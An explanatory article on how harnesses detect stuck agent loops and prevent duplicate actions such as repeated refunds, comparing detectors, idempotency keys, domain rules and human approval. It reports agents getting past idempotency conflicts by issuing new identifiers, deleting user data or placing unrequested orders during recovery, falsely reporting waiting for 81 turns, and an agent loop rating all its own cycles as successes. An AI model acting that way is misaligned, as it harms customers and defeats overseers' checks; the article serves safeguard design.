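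Longer cycles need a different check. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions. The check includes the action the model has just proposed, so it can catch a repeat before the action runs. This matters for emails and charges, because a detector that waits for the result would catch the repeat only after the email was sent or the charge was made.

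Text similarity can catch repeats that aren't identical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using a model to turn each recent action into a list of numbers, called a vector, and comparing consecutive vectors *v* and *w*:

similarity = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|).

A similarity value above 0.95 counts as a near-repeat. A harness can compare the model's written reasoning in the same way. This method can mistake separate payments for repeats, because "charge invoice 118" and "charge invoice 119" are nearly the same text.

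Other detectors check whether anything has changed, regardless of the wording. ZeptoClaw, a personal assistant program, has a threshold of three consecutive unchanged screens. A coding harness can count passing tests. In *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark in which models debug programs for graphics processors, one rule flags a run if the same error remains after three consecutive attempts, and another if the type of error changes three times within five attempts. When tightened to two consecutive attempts and two changes within four, the rules flagged every failing task, including any in which the model was still trying something useful.

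The most flexible detector is a model that reads the recent history and judges whether the agent is stuck. *CANDID* limits the cost of model calls by making them only after its pattern check finds something. The judgement is less reliable if the agent assesses its own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a web service that ran an autonomous agent loop for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 of its evaluated work cycles, while measures such as sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. A cycle passed if it produced a new analysis, so even an analysis that recognised the lack of progress could count as success.

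### A slow job and a reworded search

Suppose an agent deploys a website and checks the deployment every 30 seconds. The deployment takes ten minutes, and every check returns "in progress" until it finishes. OpenHands' rule for identical calls and results would flag the fourth check, after 90 seconds, if the model's accompanying thoughts also matched. The harness with a limit of five would tell the model "you already have this result" after two minutes. This is bad advice, because the next check may well return something new.

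Suppose an agent is looking for an invoice that isn't in the database. It searches for "invoice 118", then "June invoice 118", then "invoice no. 118", and finds nothing each time. Each call has different arguments, so a detector that looks for identical arguments never fires.

The table compares these cases with the fifty emails, assuming each email returns a new message number.

| What the detector looks for | Slow deployment | Reworded search | Fifty emails |
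|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| Same call, any result | False alarm | Missed | Caught |
| Same result, any call | False alarm | Caught | Missed |
| Similar calls | False alarm | Probably caught | Caught |

It makes more sense to set a different rule for each tool than to raise the threshold for all of them. The deployment needs about 20 status checks, and a limit that allows 20 identical checks also allows 20 identical emails. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, describes a detector in *Doom loop detection* that developers can set to observe repeated calls instead of blocking them when a tool repeats harmlessly. The status check then needs a deadline, or the agent could keep polling a job that has crashed.

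Avoiding most of the polling is often better. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description of a tool that lets a coding agent schedule when it next resumes work. The description suggests a fallback check after at least 20 minutes in case the job hangs or never sends a notification. A ten-minute deployment would then need one or two model turns instead of 20.

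Comparing results helps detect the reworded search, but flagging every similar call would interrupt a lot of good work. Chen and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in Qwen3-8B's runs, meaning calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments but the same result. Near-duplicates made up 34% of the agent's actions when the harness summarised the history. With the full history, they were more common in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed.

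OpenRouter compares all of a call's inputs by default, but developers can also supply their own definition of "the same". For receipts, they could compare only the customer and the invoice number. Fifty emails about invoice 118 would then match even if the model reworded each one, while a receipt for invoice 119 wouldn't.

### How accurate are the detectors?

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, measured both missed loops and false alarms. They ran a stock-market assistant 1,575 times and labelled 57 runs as bad cycles, in which the agent hit its step limit or kept regenerating information it already had. They then tested four detectors:

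| Detector | Bad cycles found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent links between steps | 25 of 57 | 525 |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 50 of 57 | About 115 |
| Similar outputs | 52 of 57 | 267 |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 49 of 57 | About 30 |

Many of the similarity detector's false alarms came from share-price data, because it treated long lists of prices for two different companies as similar. Requiring both signs removed most of the false alarms but led to a few missed loops. The results could be worse on new data, since George and colleagues report the settings that worked best on these same runs.

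Even the combined detector would produce mostly false alarms if loops were rare. If a share *π* of runs contain a loop, and the detector flags a share *r* of those runs and a share *f* of the others, the chance that an alarm is real is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

In this experiment, *r* was 0.86, *f* was about 0.02 and *π* was 0.036, so 62% of alarms were real. If only 1 in 1,000 runs contained a loop, about 4% of alarms would be real. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a reminder to the model, but not if it wakes an engineer.

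A trained detector did better on a different task. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge from an agent's last few thoughts and actions whether the agent was stuck. On held-out examples, 91% of its alarms were correct and it found 92% of the stuck moments. But another model had supplied the labels, and the researchers had discarded examples that received different labels when labelled repeatedly, so the remaining examples were probably easier than those in real use.

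In a simple setting, exact repetition can be a very good sign that an agent is stuck. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning. In MapReader, a text game about navigation, they counted a repeat when Jev took the same action at least three times in the same observed state. Jev solved only 3 of the 64 games with such a repeat and all 36 games without one. However, a game like this has no slow deployments to wait for, so a state that hasn't changed after two attempts is unlikely to change on the third.

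Loop detectors look for repetition, so they can miss agents that fail in other ways. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested George and colleagues' combined method on customer-service runs in which agents mostly failed by giving up early, which may involve no repetition. The loop detector scored a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 67% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Simply counting steps reached 72%. A language model acting as judge reached 43% and called 99% of the runs failures.

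### What to do with a stuck agent

A reminder is the simplest response, and it can be enough if the agent has finished its work but doesn't stop. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses with open models, prompts a model to write its summary when it repeats a tool call. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached a cap on calls.

Reminders did nothing useful for Qwen3-8B on Chen and colleagues' programming tasks. They tested several responses on the same 300 tasks:

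| Response | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the model that it is stuck | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Have the model criticise its own work first | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refuse the repeated call and return the earlier result | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 13.1 |

Small differences here may be due to chance. Refusing repeated calls prevented most of them from running, but the model still used about as many tokens because it had to write each call before the harness could refuse it. After a reminder to stop repeating itself, Qwen3-8B still had to work out what to do next, whereas RADAgent's model only had to write a summary.

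Yu and colleagues' results support this explanation. When Jev was about to repeat an action for the third time in MapReader, one version of their harness chose Jev's next-best action instead. This cut repeats beyond the limit from 5,462 to 42 and raised the success rate from 39% to 62%. Another version let a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev. This version allowed 282 such repeats but solved 97% of the games. When the stronger model chose every action, it solved 98% but cost about 40% more.

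The timing of the help seems to matter too. With GLM-5.3 as the stronger model, the agent solved 99% of the games when repetition triggered the help, compared with 74% when a similar amount of help came at random moments. The random help covered only one action at a time, which may explain part of the gap.

If help arrives only after an agent repeats itself, it can be too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. In a cooking game where Jev could ruin an ingredient, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games on its own but only 83 when it waited for Jev to repeat itself before helping. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. Similarly, if a detector waits for a third identical charge, the customer has already paid twice.

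A harness can also force the same model to change its approach. *IACDM* (2026), a method for software development with AI, blocks further test runs after several consecutive failures until the agent records a cause. Ordinary debugging can continue, because each new diagnosis resets the count. But a model can write a plausible diagnosis that is wrong, so the rule works best if something outside the model checks the diagnosis. Restarting with a fresh context is riskier if the agent has already acted, since the new context may not include what the agent did, such as making a charge.

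If the agent still makes no progress, the harness can end the run or ask a person. Ending the run is reasonable when a search keeps finding nothing, and *AgentLoop* (2026) includes an option to answer from the evidence collected so far. Asking a person is better when a payment is unresolved or the obstacle is outside the agent's control. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated software-development loop whose circuit breaker recommended stopping 11 times. Once the problems blocking it were gone, the loop resumed and proposed 14 code changes in one batch. The harness kept several of its control counters on disk, so restarting a stuck loop didn't reset them.

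## Do these mechanisms work when the model itself decides to repeat an action?

A loop detector usually reacts only after the first duplicate has gone through. An idempotency key can stop that duplicate only if the repeated request carries the original key. When a model decides to issue a refund again, it writes a new request, and the system has to identify it as the same action as before.

### What makes two requests the same action

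Write *g*(*r*) for the intention behind a request *r*, such as compensating one customer for one broken lamp, and *k*(*r*) for the key that the request carries. The service performs at most one action per key. Keys therefore match actions to intentions only if, for any two requests,

*k*(*r*) = *k*(*r*′) exactly when *g*(*r*) = *g*(*r*′).

If requests for one intention carry different keys, the service may perform the action once for each key. If requests for two intentions share a key, the service performs one and drops the other. The service can't detect either mistake because it receives only keys and arguments.

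In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), the AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby points out that a customer who sends two identical requests for a virtual machine may want two machines. In Amazon's preferred design, the caller supplies an identifier, and the service treats requests from the same caller with the same identifier as duplicates instead of guessing from their contents.

Idempotency keys suit an ordinary program because a programmer has already decided what counts as one action. In a billing script, for example, one line of code can create a key for each invoice. Saltzer and colleagues argued that only the application has the knowledge to suppress its own duplicates, but in an agent that knowledge is divided. The user knows what they want, the model interprets it, and the harness assigns the keys, usually without information about why the model made the call.

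A TinyFish newsletter attributes the failure of idempotency keys to the model's variability: "An idempotency key assumes the operation behind it is stable." But different wording doesn't defeat a key by itself. A harness can give two differently worded refunds the same key if it knows they serve one purpose, though that is hard to determine.

### Repeats without a lost message

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied repeats in which no message was lost. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, where agents write blocks of code that make several calls. If a block adds an item to a cart, saves an address and then fails while placing the order, the cart and the address have already changed. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

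The researchers found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line. The agent repeated those writes in 70.6% of them. Repeating a write is often harmless, so the researchers checked a sample of 200 cases by comparing the databases with what the task allowed. They could confirm the partial execution and judge the outcome in 143 cases, of which 30 led to a harmful recovery. Weighted to represent the full set, the rate of harmful recovery was 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 duplicated an effect, four deleted user data, and six made a wrong new write, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

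These rates aren't a good guide to current agents. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for 77 of the 143 cases, only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app. But the study shows that agents can create duplicates after an ordinary programming error, when they could have inspected the state of the service.

Trofimov and Novikov also tested whether a model can keep track of operation identifiers itself. They gave gpt-oss-20b a wrapper that required an identifier for each operation and returned the saved result if the model reused one. In 17 selected cases, 6 recoveries were harmful without the wrapper and 5 with it. When the researchers also blocked writes that bypassed the wrapper, 7 were harmful. In another version, they filled in identifiers for the work already done. The wrapper reported three conflicts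 when the model repeated that work, and each time the model got past the conflict by using a new identifier.

That is a small pilot with one model and one prompt. In Li's experiments, agents that had attached a key almost always reused it, probably because the original call was still in view. But results may be worse after a crash. Trofimov and Novikov cite *When to Cross the Rubicon*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, which found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

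If the model can't supply the identity, the harness could derive it from the call's contents. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked on the recorded runs. In 14 of the 30 harmful recoveries, a key made from all the arguments would have caught every unwanted write, and looser comparisons raised this to as many as 18. The full-argument key would also have matched about 250 writes that the task needed, across 30 cases, most of which involved no harm. In one typical pattern, the agent empties the cart after the shop rejects an order and must then add the same product again.

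Comparing fewer arguments catches more duplicates but treats more distinct actions as the same. In one task, gpt-oss-20b saved copies of an address under new names. Only the loosest comparison caught this, because it ignored the name and street, so any two addresses would have matched.

### A 40-dollar refund, twice

Suppose a customer pays 100 dollars for order 512, which contains a lamp and a clock, and the lamp arrives broken. The agent handles the complaint as follows:

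1. It refunds 40 dollars with the reason "item arrived damaged" and gets a confirmation.
2. The conversation grows long, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary that mentions the complaint but not the refund.
3. The customer writes again to ask about a replacement bulb.
4. The model reads that the lamp arrived broken, sees no refund and issues one for 40 dollars, with the reason "compensation for broken lamp".

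Both calls succeed, so nothing prompts a retry or a check. A key made by hashing the arguments changes because the reason changed. So does AWS's recommended hash of the workflow, task type and request body, since the body includes the reason. A rule that refunds can't exceed the price doesn't help either, because the customer has received only 80 of the 100 dollars.

A rule of one refund per order stops the duplicate. The refund service keeps a table in which each order number can appear only once, and adds the entry in the same indivisible step that authorises the refund. When the reworded request arrives, the database rejects it. This is a domain rule, a restriction that comes from the business rather than from the form of the request.

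A tool can get part of this effect with a key. In *Agent-First Tool API*, each tool lists the fields that make up its key, so a refund tool could list only the order number. AWS describes a similar option for requests whose contents partly change each time. But *Agent-First Tool API* keeps a key for only 24 hours by default. If the customer writes again after two days, a second refund would go through, while a permanent database rule would still block it.

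The service should return the earlier refund along with the rejection, so the model can tell the customer about it. Some evidence suggests that accurate information of this kind helps. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested how often agents recovered from an error they had already committed. They recovered in 50% of cases with an unedited history, and in 66% when a truthful note giving the correct value was added. Recovery fell to 44% when the history instead presented that value as the agent's own completed action, although the error had not been fixed. The experiment tested a misleading record rather than a missing one, but in both cases the model's history doesn't match the world.

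### When the rule blocks a real refund

A week later the customer opens the second box and finds that the clock, also worth 40 dollars, is broken. The company owes another refund, but the rule blocks it.

The company could allow one refund per item. That rule works for the clock, but it would block a customer who gets 10 dollars back for a scratch on the lamp and later returns the lamp for the other 30. The company could instead allow one refund per item and reason, with the reason chosen from a fixed list. But the model would choose the reason, and if it chose "damaged" the first time and "goodwill" the second, the duplicate refund would go through.

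Every extra field makes the rule less likely to block a legitimate refund. But if the model fills in the field, its judgement again decides whether two refunds are the same. Fields that come from outside the model, such as the number on a returned parcel, are safer. Where there is no such field, the best choice may be a strict rule with a person to review the exceptions.

### Which safeguard covers which repeat

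The table below compares the safeguards, with the refund as the main example. It assumes that:

- The harness saves a new key for each decision by the model, and the service honours the key.
- For read-back, the harness shows the model up-to-date records before every write.
- The circuit breaker counts errors, and the loop detector reacts to the third similar call.
- The spending cap covers model and cloud costs, but not the money refunded.
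- The domain rule allows one refund per order, and the company has written comparable limits for other actions.

"Limits loss" means that the control lets at least one unwanted action through but stops a long series.

| Source of the repeat | Key | Read-back | Retry or step limit | Breaker | Loop detector | Spending cap | Domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Prevents | Prevents | Limits loss | Limits loss | Limits loss | Does nothing | Prevents |
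| Late commit | Prevents | Does nothing | Limits loss | Limits loss | Limits loss | Does nothing | Prevents |
| Redelivery | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents |
| Crash and replay | Prevents | Prevents | Limits loss | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents |
| Exact repeat by the model | Does nothing | Prevents | Limits loss | Does nothing | Limits loss | Limits loss | Prevents |
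| Reworded repeat by the model | Does nothing | Prevents | Limits loss | Does nothing | Limits loss | Limits loss | Prevents |
| Wrongly judged goal | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits loss | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits loss | Limits loss |
| Two agents acting on one request | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents |
| Many distinct but needless actions | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits loss | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits loss | Limits loss |

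Several of these entries are open to dispute. A key doesn't prevent an exact repeat because each new decision gets a new key. Using a hash of the arguments as the key would prevent the repeat, but it would also block intended second purchases. The entries for keys also depend on whether the service honors them. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every write, but five workflows used services that ignored the keys, and these workflows produced duplicates in all 400 trials after acknowledgements were lost.

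Read-back can prevent a reworded repeat because the model sees "40 dollars, item arrived damaged" in the list and can recognise the refund, though this is harder if the list contains several similar ones. The check has to happen before every write. The usual practice of checking only after an error would miss the repeated refund, since both calls succeeded.

A loop detector limits reworded repeats only if it compares the order number or the meaning of the calls. It rarely helps when the agent can see its work but misjudges what remains to be done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It asked the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A deadline would end this loop, but a detector that allows waiting would not.

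If two agents pick up the same complaint at the same moment, both may check for an earlier refund, find none, and reasonably issue one. The idempotency key that Mansoor and colleagues propose includes the agent's identifier, so identical requests from the two agents have different keys and both refunds go through. A key built from the complaint's ticket number would prevent the second refund if both harnesses used it.

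Agents that share work can also conflict without duplicating each other's actions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that publish incompatible updates to the same file, which the file's owner then has to order or merge.

The same paper gives an example of distinct actions that are wrong only in combination. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, exceeding the budget. The agent then cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. A domain rule on the total would prevent this only if the software reserved money from the budget before each booking, rather than checking the total afterwards.

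### What would have stopped the documented cases?

The public accounts are incomplete, so it is possible to say only which control would plausibly have worked.

| Case | Control | When it would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| The DN42 scan | A ban on large machines, or a limit of one stack | Before the first machine, or at the second stack |
| The accounting agent | A breaker that counts this agent's errors with this tool | After about five failed calls |
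| The 47,000-dollar conversation | A budget for the whole conversation | In the second week, with a cap of 500 dollars a week |
| Codex's 826 child tasks | A limit on child tasks | At the 21st task, with a limit of 20 |
| Pan's triple charge | One key per customer message, or one charge per order | At the second charge |

In the DN42 case, an idempotency key might have helped if software retried the deployment, but Lan Tian's description doesn't make clear whether software or the model repeated it. A limit of one stack for the agent's account blocks a second one in either case. A cap based on billing data would probably have acted too late, because the agent ran for only about as long as the billing delay that InfoQ describes.

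The accounting agent is the clearest case for a circuit breaker. At an average of 3.33 dollars a call, stopping the agent after five failed calls would have limited the bill to about 17 dollars instead of 50,000, plus the cost of any calls already running in parallel. Idempotency keys would not have reduced the bill if each attempt was a new decision by the model.

If Anhaia's weekly figures are right, the two conversing agents cost $127 in the first week and $891 in the second. A weekly cap of $500 would have stopped them in the second week, after $627 in total. In the Codex case, a limit of 20 child tasks would have kept the cost to about $1,900 at the reported average, instead of $78,000. A loop detector might have missed all 826 child tasks if each did different work.

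Pan's case is the only one in the table that a better choice of key would clearly have solved. The table may understate the value of keys, because people publish accounts of huge bills but not of a second 40-dollar charge that a key prevented. Limits and budgets are better suited to preventing the large bills, which came mostly from agents that did too much.

### The case for infrastructure

Some engineers think the software around the model should enforce all of these mechanisms. In *The Idempotency Problem in Agentic Tool Calling*, Pan writes, "This isn't an AI problem. It's a distributed systems problem". He argues that telling the agent to use the payment tool only once doesn't work, because an agent that repeats a payment may have no information that its first call succeeded. Idempotency keys tied to the workflow's steps protect the customer from a duplicate charge whether or not the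 agent has that information.

Li's results support much of Pan's argument. Duplicates fell sharply when every simulated service accepted keys, even though the models were unchanged. But Pan goes too far in dismissing instructions, since Li's agents created more duplicates when their instructions didn't ask for exactly-once behaviour.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) takes enforcement further by treating everything a model produces as a proposal. A deterministic gate checks each proposal against declared rules and the current state of the workflow, and only the gate can make a change permanent. With a rule of one refund per order, the gate could reject the reworded refund even though it has a new key. The gate reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6% in the paper's tests. In two small pilots, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and none that broke a declared rule got through.

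The guarantee covers only what the rules specify. Chang and Geng explicitly make no claim that their system detects hazards the rules omit, and they leave each application's engineers to write good rules. The infrastructure can enforce "one refund per order", but a person has to know that the business wants this rule.

Tools for analysing agents have a similar gap. Hou and colleagues' IAL-Scan looks for missing limits in source code but excludes "purely semantic no-progress behavior that cannot be inferred statically". An agent that rewrites the same report twenty times may have no visible fault in its code. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* also excludes planning errors, such as booking the wrong city, and systems that never finish.

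Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had no behaviour labels. The protocol's standard labels also have no field for an idempotency key or for a way to check what happened to a request. Some of these tools may prevent duplicates internally, but a harness can't detect this from the labels.

### The case for better models

The opposite view is that the problem will shrink as models improve. Recognizing that "item arrived damaged" and "compensation for broken lamp" describe one complaint requires understanding language, and a model can do this even if no programmer foresaw the case. In Li's tests, frontier models almost never duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement, while weaker models often did. A model that understands the business may also recognize that the broken clock deserves a separate refund, a distinction that a rigid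 rule doesn't make.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, 29.5% of the older models' recoveries were harmful, compared with 14.6% for models from 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence of progress, because nearly all the newer cases came from one model, gpt-oss-20b. Its errors also differed from those of the older models, as 7 of its 11 harmful recoveries were deletions or wrong new writes, not duplicates. Across the whole sample, a detector of repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. If better models mainly eliminate simple repeats, the remaining errors may be harder to detect automatically.

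Better reasoning also can't replace missing information. If the summary omits the refund and the agent has no way to look it up, the context may be the same whether or not the customer has received the money. Even a perfect model would then have to treat both cases alike. It could ask someone, but it couldn't work out the answer itself. Li's proof about late requests has the same structure.

Models may not use the information even when it is present. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs from older systems. In 68 of them, the agents had evidence against their error before the end, but they acted on it in only 7. In some runs, the agent made a new plan after a loop detector fired, but it kept its mistaken belief and the loop returned in another form. Newer models would probably do better. None of these runs changed an outside system, so they provide little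 evidence about payments.

### The case for domain rules and approval

Domain rules have the best coverage in the table because they don't depend on how the repeat arose. The same restriction on order 512 applies whether the original request arrives late, the harness crashes or the model forgets that it already acted. The rule also remains in place when the company changes its model or harness.

But many actions have no obvious rule. A company can't sensibly limit itself to one email per customer, and two support tickets from the same person may concern different faults. A rule against repeated orders doesn't help if the first order is for the wrong product. Someone has to maintain the rules as the business changes, and a forgotten rule can block customers long after the reason for it has gone.

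Human approval can cover actions that are hard to describe in advance, but the person needs the right information. Along with the request, the screen should show that order 512 has already had a refund. If it shows only "refund 40 dollars for a broken lamp", the request looks reasonable and the person will probably approve it.

An approval has to be single-use too, or the software can turn one decision by a person into several payments, as happened in Khan's LangGraph test. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) checks whether one authorisation can produce more than one effect. In one checkout system, the ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key but the MCP version does not, and the analysis shows that replaying a request without a key can repeat the payment and the order. The paper's corrected version makes the key mandatory and ties it to the caller, the tool, the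 checkout session and a fingerprint of the request. The agent could still open a second checkout session for the same purchase, so the approval should name the purchase as well as the session.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude also judged which controls could have addressed each failure. Human review could have addressed the failure in 33% of the runs, compared with 67% for a fixed agreement on what the task required and 74% for an independent model that read the evidence. These are judgements about old transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. They suggest that the task still needs to be clearly defined even when a person reviews the work.

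Human approval is more practical when a domain rule selects the cases to review. If a company issues 1,000 refunds a month and 2% are second refunds on the same order, a person has to review only 20. The reviewer sees the earlier refund on the screen and can approve the refund for the broken clock while rejecting the second one for the lamp.
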